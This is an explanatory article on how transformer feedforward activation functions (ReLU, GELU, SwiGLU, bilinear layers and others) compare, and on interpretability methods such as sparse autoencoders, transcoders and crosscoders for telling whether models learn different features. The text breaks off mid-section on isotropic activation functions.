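# How the feedforward nonlinearity shapes what transformers learn

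## What does the feedforward nonlinearity do, and what are the alternatives?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks to predict the next token. In each block, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then the feedforward layer, often called the MLP, processes each position separately. The feedforward layer contains a nonlinear function called the activation function.

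Designers have changed the feedforward activation function several times since the first transformer in 2017, mostly because a new one slightly lowered the loss (the model's average prediction error). A new function might also change what the network learns, how the network organizes it, or only how easily people can interpret the result. Researchers who study models' internals care which of these happens because their methods all have to account for this function.

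### One block, one neuron at a time

Neither part of a block overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds to it. The running total is the *residual stream*, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. (A normalisation step also rescales the vector before each layer; the formulas below leave it out.)

The feedforward layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies the activation function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, uses a version without added constants, which for an activation function $\phi$ comes to

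$$\text{FFN}(x) = \phi(xW_1)\,W_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ is the up-projection, since it usually makes the vector longer: from 768 numbers to 3,072 in Shazeer's baseline. The down-projection $W_2$ brings it back to 768. Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle belongs to one *neuron*, and the same formula is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot w_i)\, o_i$$

Here $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_1$ and $o_i$ is row $i$ of $W_2$. The dot product $x \cdot w_i$, the neuron's *pre-activation*, measures how far the residual stream points along the neuron's read direction $w_i$. The activation function turns that number into the neuron's activation. The layer adds the write direction $o_i$, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. A neuron's activation doesn't depend on the other neurons in its layer, so two vectors and one scalar function describe the neuron completely. That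 is a large part of why neurons looked like the natural place to start interpreting a network.

Now take $\phi$ away. The layer computes $(xW_1)W_2$, which equals $x(W_1W_2)$, and $W_1W_2$ is just one 768-by-768 matrix. All 3,072 neurons collapse into a single linear map with an eighth of the parameters. As Kunc and Kléma (2024), in *Three Decades of Activations*, put it in their survey of 400 activation functions, a typical network without a nonlinearity would only model a weighted sum of its inputs. (A transformer would keep some nonlinearity in its attention, but its feedforward layers would add almost nothing.)

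Suppose the residual stream carries two signals, each 0 or 1: $a$ for "this text is French" and $b$ for "this token is a number". The next layers need a signal that is on only when both are on. A linear map cannot produce it. Its output has the form $\alpha a + \beta b + c$. For this to be 0 when both signals are off, $c$ must be 0. For it to be 0 when only one signal is on, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be 0 too, and then the output is always 0. A neuron can produce the signal with a threshold, by computing $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$, or with a multiplication, by computing $a \times b$. Most of the alternatives below use one of these methods or a mixture of both.

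### Functions of one number

The original transformer used ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU instead, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). Swish came a little later. In the formulas below, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The plain square is included for comparison.

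| Function | Formula | $z=-1$ | $z=1$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| Swish | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
| Squared ReLU | $\max(0, z)^2$ | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Plain square | $z^2$ | 1 | 1 | 9 |

GELU and Swish look like ReLU with the corner rounded off, and they nearly match it for large inputs. As the input falls below zero, their output dips below zero and then climbs back toward it, so Swish gives −0.27 at −1 but only −0.03 at −5. They are therefore not *order-preserving*, since a larger input can give a smaller output. ReLU and squared ReLU are order-preserving, although both send every negative input to zero. The plain square is not order-preserving either, and it gives the same output for −1 and 1.

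### Functions that multiply two numbers

A *gated linear unit*, or GLU, gives every neuron a second read direction. The layer projects the input twice, passes one projection (the gate) through an activation function, and multiplies the two results number by number. As a sum over neurons it is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot w_i)\,(x \cdot v_i)\, o_i$$

where $v_i$ is the extra read direction. The original GLU of Dauphin and colleagues used the sigmoid for $\phi$. Shazeer put other functions in its place and named the results after them. Leaving $\phi$ out altogether gives the *bilinear layer*, an idea that Dauphin and colleagues had already floated and credited to Mnih and Hinton. In the next table $g$ is the gate's pre-activation and $u$ is the other projection, which stays at 2 throughout.

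| Layer | Formula | $g=-1$ | $g=1$ | $g=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | $\sigma(g)\,u$ | 0.54 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| ReGLU | $\max(0,g)\,u$ | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| GEGLU | $g\,\Phi(g)\,u$ | −0.32 | 1.68 | 5.99 |
| SwiGLU | $g\,\sigma(g)\,u$ | −0.54 | 1.46 | 5.72 |
| Bilinear | $g\,u$ | −2 | 2 | 6 |

On the right of the table, ReGLU, GEGLU, SwiGLU and the bilinear layer give nearly the same outputs. They differ when the gate is negative. ReGLU then outputs zero, SwiGLU and GEGLU let a little of the signal through, and the bilinear layer lets it all through with its sign reversed. Changing $u$ to −2 would flip the sign of every nonzero entry, so a gated neuron can push the residual stream either way along its write direction, while a ReLU neuron can push it only one way.

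Some of these functions are special cases of others. If the two read directions of a ReGLU neuron are the same, so that $u = g$, it computes $\max(0,g)^2$, which is squared ReLU. A bilinear neuron with equal read directions computes the plain square. Swish has the general form $\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, usually with $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, the sigmoid approaches a step function, so Swish approaches ReLU. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so Swish becomes $z/2$, as *Ghost in the Kernel* points out. This makes an ungated feedforward layer linear, but a gated layer still computes half the product of two projections, which is a bilinear layer up to scale. Increasing $\beta$ from zero therefore takes a gated layer from bilinear through SwiGLU towards ReGLU.

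This suggests a rough ordering of the nonlinearities. ReLU is at one end because it is *piecewise linear*, meaning it consists of straight segments joined at a corner. GELU and Swish round off the corner. Squared ReLU and ReGLU are quadratic on one side of a boundary and zero on the other, and SwiGLU and GEGLU smooth that boundary. The bilinear layer is at the other end because it is a single polynomial of degree two with no boundary. The ordering is rough because it combines how sharply a function switches and how fast it grows, which don't always change together.

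The choice of nonlinearity affects how easily a layer can be understood from its weights. To know what a ReLU layer does to an input, one must first work out which neurons that input switches on. Each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of input coordinates, with the same coefficients for every input, so standard linear algebra, such as eigendecomposition (discussed later), applies directly to the weights.

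### Shazeer's comparison

The gated variants became dominant because of a three-page paper by Shazeer, who trained transformers that were identical except for the feedforward layer. The models followed the base version of T5, an encoder-decoder transformer with 12 layers in each half, and learned to fill in missing stretches of web text.

Gated feedforward layers have three weight matrices and ordinary ones have two, so at equal width the gated layers would have 50% more parameters. Shazeer compensated by cutting their hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. Both kinds of layer then have 4,718,592 parameters ($2 \times 768 \times 3{,}072 = 3 \times 768 \times 2{,}048$). The gated models therefore have fewer neurons, which matters when comparing neurons across the two kinds of model.

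| Activation | Hidden width | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | 3,072 | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Bilinear | 2,048 | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 2,048 | 1.944 | 1.636 |

The losses are log-perplexities on held-out text, so lower is better. Shazeer trained four models of each kind for the shorter runs, and the standard deviation of their losses was 0.005 for the first three rows and 0.010 for SwiGLU. He trained only one model of each kind at full length, so differences of a few thousandths in the final losses mean very little. The three ungated functions, ReLU, GELU and Swish, finished within 0.006 of one another, which is too close to separate them. All five gated variants had lower final losses than these three.

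The bilinear layer did surprisingly well. It has no activation function, yet it finished 0.029 below ReLU, about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement. ReGLU, which adds a ReLU to the bilinear layer's gate, finished at 1.645, only 0.003 better than plain bilinear. So in this experiment most of the benefit came from multiplying two projections, and the choice of gate function mattered less. Results on language-understanding tests after further training were noisier. The SuperGLUE average rose from 72.76 with ReLU to 73.81 with bilinear and 74.56 with SwiGLU, while bilinear and ReLU tied on the older GLUE tests.

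Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of these layers to "divine benevolence". There are better explanations now; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the advantage mainly to faster optimisation. For interpretability, though, comparing losses is of limited use, because models with the same loss could represent quite different things, and a difference in loss could come from representing much the same things with different precision.

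### What current models use

SwiGLU is now the most common choice. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* lists the switch from GELU to SwiGLU among the few visible changes between GPT-2 in 2019 and the open models of 2024 and 2025. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen were early adopters, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as typical models that use it today. GEGLU is less common, but the test models in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) include a T5 v1.1 model and a Gemma configuration that use it.

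The main exception is NVIDIA, whose *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU in its mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers holds many small feedforward networks and sends every token through only a few of them. Two NVIDIA researchers, Loshchilov and Ginsburg, later tested that choice in *Training nGPT* (2026). They trained models of six sizes, from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, with squared ReLU and with SwiGLU, at equal parameter counts and equal computation. SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size, and its advantage in training loss grew from 0.42% at the smallest to 0.99% at the largest. It ran up to 5% slower, but they judged the lower loss well worth the slowdown. Their models are hybrids that keep most of their vectors at length one, so the exact percentages may not carry over to an ordinary transformer, but SwiGLU's advantage is consistent with other developers' practice.

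The newest large models have started to modify SwiGLU because its output, a product of two projections, grows quadratically when both are large. *PowLU* (2026) attributes extreme values during pre-training to this growth. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that loss spikes consistently accompanied such outliers in its mixture-of-experts layers. DeepSeek clamped the linear projection between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, which removed the outliers without hurting performance.

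Moonshot AI went further. Its Kimi-K2.6 still used SwiGLU, SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) reported in April, but the model card for its 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists something called SiTU-GLU. SiTU stands for Sigmoid Tanh Unit, and Kimi (2026), Moonshot's own announcement, credits it with better control of activations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, give the formula:

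$$\left[4\tanh(g/4)\,\sigma(g)\right]\left[25\tanh(u/25)\right]$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is almost a straight line near zero, so SiTU is nearly the same as SwiGLU for small inputs. With $g=1$ and $u=2$, SiTU gives 1.43 and SwiGLU gives 1.46. For large inputs they differ much more. With $g = u = 30$, SiTU gives 83 and SwiGLU gives 900. Neither SiTU nor DeepSeek's clamped version can exceed 100 in absolute value.

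None of these models uses a plain bilinear layer. If anything, the caps make their layers less like bilinear ones, since no nonconstant polynomial stays bounded. Results about purely multiplicative layers therefore apply only approximately to the layers companies deploy, and the match is closest when the inputs are moderate and the gates are open.

### Features, and where a network can put them

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in the model's activations and that the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. This may not hold for everything a model represents.

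A vector of 768 numbers can hold at most 768 features if their directions are all at right angles to each other. A model can hold more by letting the directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, the vector has a component of −0.5 along each of the other two directions, even though those features are off. This is called interference. A ReLU removes it by turning both −0.5s into zeros, while a squaring function turns each into 0.25, so some interference remains. It is therefore at least plausible that the activation function affects how much superposition a network can tolerate. But this example uses one hand-picked arrangement with one feature on at a time, and training might find a different arrangement that suits squaring.

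A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated features, such as French text and chemical formulas. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one. Polysemantic neurons can also occur in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. If the feature directions don't line up with the neuron axes, each feature is spread across many neurons.

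Whether features have any reason to line up with individual neurons depends on the architecture. ReLU turns the hidden vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees to get $(1.41, 0)$, ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The results differ, so ReLU's effect depends on the choice of axes, and the axes it acts on are called a *privileged basis*. Without the activation function, both routes would give the same result and the choice of axes would be arbitrary. This is roughly true of the residual stream, since layers only add to it and apply linear maps to it, so the architecture gives features little reason to align with its axes. A privileged basis makes alignment possible but does not guarantee that any particular neuron will mean anything.

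### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Saying that an activation function "changes the features" can mean at least four things: the model learns different features, represents them in a different place, computes them differently, or makes them easier for people to interpret. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

Two trained models, one with ReLU layers and one with bilinear layers, can both learn the signal for a number in a French text, the feature discussed earlier, but represent it differently. The feature might have its own neuron in one model and be spread across two hundred neurons in the other. Someone comparing the models neuron by neuron might then wrongly conclude that only the first had learned it. Even within one model, rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match can make every coordinate look different while leaving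 the model's outputs exactly the same.

*Readability* can also change on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Training a better one makes the features easier to find without changing the model. Similarly, a bilinear layer is easier to read because its weights can be decomposed with linear algebra, but it may hold the same features as a SwiGLU layer that is harder to decompose this way.

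The two models compute the feature differently, even if they match in every other respect. One uses a threshold, $\max(0, a+b-1)$, and the other uses a product, $a \times b$. While $a$ and $b$ are always 0 or 1, no test of the outputs can distinguish them. But if both signals are −1, as can easily happen with directions in a real residual stream, the threshold gives 0 and the product gives 1. The bilinear neuron then activates as if it had found a number in a French text, despite strong evidence against both. This matters for auditing, which means examining a model to find behaviour that its ordinary outputs may not reveal, because a difference that appears only on unusual inputs may be the important one.

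## How can one tell whether two models have learned different features?

The simplest way to find out what a neuron does is to run the model over a lot of text and read the passages that activate the neuron most. If they are all in French, the neuron may detect French. This gives some idea of how easy the neuron is to interpret and whether a feature aligns with it, but it leaves out the weaker activations, which can make up most of the neuron's response.

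Matching individual neurons is a poor way to compare two models. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with Mamba, a language model of similar size that isn't a transformer. They matched each Pythia neuron with the Mamba neuron whose activations on the same text correlated best with it, and found almost no similarity. But they also cite earlier work that found counterparts for only 1% to 5% of neurons between transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. Since even models of the same design have so few matching neurons, a lack of matches is weak evidence that two models have learned different features.

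### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for features that may be spread over many neurons. Researchers record a model's activation vectors $x$ at one point, often the residual stream after some block, and train a small network to rebuild them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the standard version:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

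The vector $z$ has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than $x$ has. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, each scaled by how active its feature is, plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

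An SAE has its own nonlinearity, whatever the model uses. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that a ReLU feature is on everywhere to one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK keeps only the most active features on, which suits concepts that point at different angles. If a new activation function moved a model's concepts from one layout to the other, the same SAE might find them in only one of the two models, even though both had learned them.

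SAEs mainly help identify which features a model represents. They also give each feature a direction, but these directions can't be compared across separately trained models, which have no common axes. Researchers therefore compare models by matching features that are active at the same times. Wang and colleagues ran a million tokens through Pythia and Mamba and found, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. These correlations averaged 0.74.

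That number is hard to interpret on its own, so they added two controls. The average correlation was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from another seed, and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia. Most of the shortfall from 1 came from retraining the SAEs, and changing the whole architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Mamba had a small advantage because it has twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidate features. The near-perfect matches were also mostly simple features that respond to single tokens. More complex features typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8, and an average could hide real differences among them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal* (2024) also compares the geometry of the matched feature sets. Still, replacing an activation function is a much smaller change than replacing a transformer with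 Mamba, and its effect could easily be too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

### What an additive dictionary can miss

An SAE's decoder can only add scaled feature vectors. Suppose $a$ is 1 for French text, $b$ is 1 for a number, and the model's vector is $a\,d_1 + b\,d_2 + ab\,d_3$, where a feedforward layer writes the last term only when both are on. No sum of fixed multiples of $d_1$ and $d_2$ gives the $d_3$ term, so the SAE needs a third feature for "number in a French text". Nothing in its dictionary connects that feature to the other two.

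Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the ordinary encoder and add products to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + Az + \lambda_2\, B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3\, \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z)$$

Here $z \otimes z$ contains all products of two activations and $z \otimes z \otimes z$ all products of three. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $\Gamma$ hold the directions for single features, pairs and triples, respectively. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero leaves an ordinary SAE. With 16,384 features there are too many pairs to give each its own parameters, so the products go through a small shared space, often of 64 dimensions. On GPT-2 small this adds about 3% to the SAE's parameters. In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature combine to represent Starbucks.

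Koromilas and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on four language models, with three ways of enforcing sparsity. Reconstruction error was about the same for both kinds. They also tested how well the SAE features could classify texts by language, topic, sentiment and so on, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 100. With one feature per task, the polynomial version scored about 8 points higher on average. The table gives the TopK results. Its five-feature scores are the one-feature scores plus the gains they report.

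| Model | SAE, 1 feature | PolySAE, 1 feature | SAE, 5 features | PolySAE, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

With five features, the lead shrinks on all three smaller models and becomes a clear deficit on Gemma. Across all twelve set-ups, it falls from about 8 points to about 5.5. The ordinary SAEs evidently contained much of the same information but spread it over more features.

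The product terms seem to capture more than which features tend to occur together. Their strength had almost no correlation with how often two features were active at once (0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features). GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the pairs and scored 12% of them above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. The steering test is less convincing because it didn't test the products themselves. Adding two PolySAE directions to GPT-2's residual stream raised the rank of the target word in 230 of 324 cases and beat ordinary SAE directions on 21 of 27 concepts. But the added vector was the sum of the two features' own directions, so the test shows only that training with products improved the linear part of the dictionary.

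A product in the decoder describes the resulting vector, but it isn't evidence that the layer multiplied anything. When the signals are always 0 or 1, a ReLU layer can write the $ab\,d_3$ term as well as a bilinear layer can. So we can't infer from the activation function alone that a bilinear model needs a polynomial dictionary more than a ReLU model does.

### Transcoders and gradients

To get closer to how a layer computes its features, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a sparse network to imitate the feedforward layer. Their transcoder has the same form as a ReLU SAE, but its target is the layer's output:

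$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{FFN}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The advantage is that one can then trace connections between layers. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one transcoder to feature $j$ in a later one, at the same token, is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the earlier feature's output direction and $e_j$ is the later feature's input direction. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights and holds for every input. By the same method Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small whose weights favoured pieces of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski", without looking at any text. The features are also about as readable as those of SAEs. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, the raters found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

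The transcoder's ReLU replaces the layer's own nonlinearity, so transcoders trained on a bilinear layer and on a SwiGLU layer would both represent their layer as a set of thresholds. They can show which input features lead to which output features, but they are poor evidence of whether the original layer used a threshold or a product.

Transcoders may also fit some layers better than others. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) tested different activation functions in another kind of sparse replacement layer. Using the model's own GELU instead of ReLU cut the error by up to half. On Llama-3.2-3B, which uses SwiGLU, ReLU and GELU encoders had almost ten times the error of a Swish-gated one. Some of that gap may be because a gated encoder is more flexible. Whatever the cause, someone who fitted ReLU transcoders to a ReLU model and a SwiGLU model could mistake a worse fit for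 a difference in features.

Gradient attribution keeps the real layer but approximates it with a linear function at the current input. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, the slope changes with the input, so the result describes the layer only at that input. The sum of the input coordinates, each multiplied by its gradient, also depends on the activation function. For a ReLU neuron with no bias, this sum is exactly the neuron's activation, but for a bilinear neuron it is twice the activation, because doubling the input quadruples the activation.

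*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) approximates Swish (also called SiLU) as linear by treating the sigmoid in $z\,\sigma(z)$ as a constant. At a pre-activation of −2, the sigmoid is 0.12, and a line through the origin with that slope gives the correct output of −0.24. However, the true slope of Swish there is −0.09. The approximation therefore divides up the current output correctly, but it predicts that a small increase in the input would raise the output when it would actually lower it.

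### Ablation, patching and weights

Researchers have to intervene on a model to establish whether it uses a feature. Ablation removes a feature or neuron, usually by setting its activation to zero, and patching copies an activation from one run into another. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used both on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Copying the output of a single attention head from a run with other names was enough to switch the answer to a name from that run.

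SAE features for particular names had weaker effects. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits (the model's raw scores), compared with an average preference of 3.73. With fifteen removed together, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts. More selective features tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). So two models could have matching features but rely on them to very different degrees, and comparing their SAE features would not reveal the difference.

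Ablating a neuron by setting its output to zero is a different intervention for different activation functions. Zero is the normal off state of a ReLU neuron. A sigmoid neuron never outputs zero, so ablation puts the model in a state it has never been in. A bilinear neuron outputs zero only when one of its two projections is zero. Replacing the output with its average often disrupts the model less, but what the average represents also depends on the activation function.

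The remaining option is to read the weights. The weights of a bilinear layer directly show how it computes its output, but in a ReLU or SwiGLU layer one also has to know how strongly a given input activates each neuron. Comparing two models' weights has the same problem of arbitrary axes as comparing their feature directions, although tensor similarity offers a more principled comparison for multiplicative networks.

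### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids having to match two separately trained dictionaries. It takes the activations of models A and B on the same text and learns one set of features for both. Each feature $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors together, again with some limit on how many features are active. The lengths of the two directions then show which model has the feature:

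$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, a value near 1 means only A has it, and a value near 0 means only B has it. This is the most direct test of which features differ, and it works even when the models have different widths or activation functions.

The crosscoder is biased towards finding shared features, since a feature that helps to rebuild both vectors reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) saw this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average $R$ of only 0.89. To counter the bias, they reserved some features for each model and fixed the other model's directions for those features at zero. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that only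 one model had, but usually produced more false positives. On the real models, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

That method is useful for discovering differences, but it cannot count them, because the number of "exclusive" features depends largely on what share of features the researchers choose to reserve (5% in the Llama–Qwen comparison).

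### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally the two models would have the same number of parameters and the same loss, but often they can't have both. The SwiGLU and squared-ReLU models of Loshchilov and Ginsburg, for example, differed in loss despite equal parameters and computation. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), bilinear layers did equally well for the same training time and slightly worse for the same data. A sensible compromise is to compare the models at equal computation and again at checkpoints with equal loss. If their features differ in the same way both times, the difference is less likely to come from one model having learned more.

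The dictionaries also need to match. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) first reported 283 selective features in a Mamba model and 170 in a transformer, then withdrew the comparison because the two SAEs had inputs of very different sizes. With equal input and dictionary sizes, the counts were 115 and 20. Comparing SAEs trained on the hidden neurons of ordinary and gated layers raises the same problem, because gated layers usually have fewer neurons. The residual stream is safer because its width can be the same in both models.

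One run of each model isn't enough. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight copies of a GPT-2-sized model, of which five converged. A score for how well a neuron's weights identify its strongest inputs ranged from 33.6 to 38.4 among those five and was higher still in the three that failed. A four-point gap between single runs with different activation functions would therefore not show that the functions led to different features. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), one of five small transformers with a Swish gate failed to learn modular addition, which lowered the average accuracy to 85.9%, while the other four reached about 99.6%. In the same paper, specialisation among experts followed each seed's initial weights, whether the gate used GELU or Swish. Both versions should therefore start from the same weights where their weight matrices have the same shapes.

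Some measures favour one activation function by construction. If Oskin's score ranks inputs by activation, a strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid always reaches its ceiling, because it keeps the pre-activations in the same order. GELU is not strictly increasing, so it can fall short. When Oskin used average activations instead, which allowed either function to fall short, sigmoid reached 0.98 of its ceiling and GELU 0.81. Counting zeros similarly favours ReLU, which sets every negative input to zero. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with ReLU, GELU and Swish performed about equally well, but the ReLU model produced far more zeros.

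Standard SAE scores can also mislead. In many models, early feedforward layers write a few enormous activations that put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Activation functions grow at different rates, so they could plausibly produce different outliers, and two models' explained variance might then differ for reasons unrelated to their features. To correct for this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. Automatic readability scores need an untrained network as a control, because random transformers can score similarly to trained ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

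Above all, a comparison needs a baseline for how much features vary between random seeds, both for the models and for the SAEs. Without one, a researcher could compare a model with itself and conclude that it had learned different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same Llama 3 8B feedforward network, shared only 30% of them. The paper also found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. The features that look most important can be the least stable. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE.

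### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a comparison of SAE or crosscoder features between language models that differ only in their activation function. Oskin trained suitable models, with GELU, ReLU, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth, strictly increasing relative of ReLU), but chose to examine the weights instead of using SAEs.

The closest case is *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), in which Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati trained two five-layer models on a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One model had ordinary (dense) feedforward layers and the other had mixture-of-experts layers, with equal numbers of active parameters. A crosscoder on the third layer's output explained about 87% of the variance and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

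Those counts are hard to interpret. An initial, standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models were almost unrelated, and Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that it probably overstated the sharing. But models trained separately from scratch have no common axes, so one would expect unrelated directions even for a feature that both have learned. For the same reason, it is odd that their final version forces a set of shared features to have the same direction in both models. They also report no crosscoder between two dense models with different seeds, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the experts.

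The evidence for activation functions is even more limited. It consists of scores for individual neurons, measurements of how many directions the activations use, and solutions to toy tasks. These can reveal a good deal about where features are located, how layers compute them and how readable they are, but any claim that two activation functions lead a language model to learn the same or different features is still an inference.

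## Does the nonlinearity decide whether features line up with neurons?

An elementwise activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the hidden layer a privileged basis. Training might still produce features that don't line up with individual neurons, and superposition makes this more likely.

### Rotating the neurons

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, one for "this text is French" ($a$) and one for "this token is a number" ($b$). Rotating the hidden space by 45 degrees gives two mixed neurons, and the next layer can undo the rotation:

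$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\quad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad a = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2},\quad b = \frac{h_2-h_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Without an activation function, the two networks are equivalent. The table shows what happens when the mixed neurons pass through a ReLU.

| Signals $(a, b)$ | Mixed neurons $(h_1, h_2)$ | Recovered, linear | Recovered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
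| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The rotated network fails when a number appears in text that isn't French. ReLU sets the negative $h_1$ to zero, so the next layer recovers half of each signal. The original network doesn't make this mistake, because its neurons never go negative on these inputs.

For a layer of any width, a rotation $R$ of the hidden vector $h$ leaves the function unchanged only if $\phi(hR)R^\top = \phi(h)$ for every $h$. A linear layer satisfies this condition for all rotations. An elementwise activation function satisfies it for little more than permutations, which renumber the neurons. Tanh also allows sign flips, and ReLU also allows multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number. None of these operations mixes two neurons.

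Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, starts from the opposite requirement, that the function must commute with every rotation. It then has the form

$$f(h) = \sigma(\|h\|)\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

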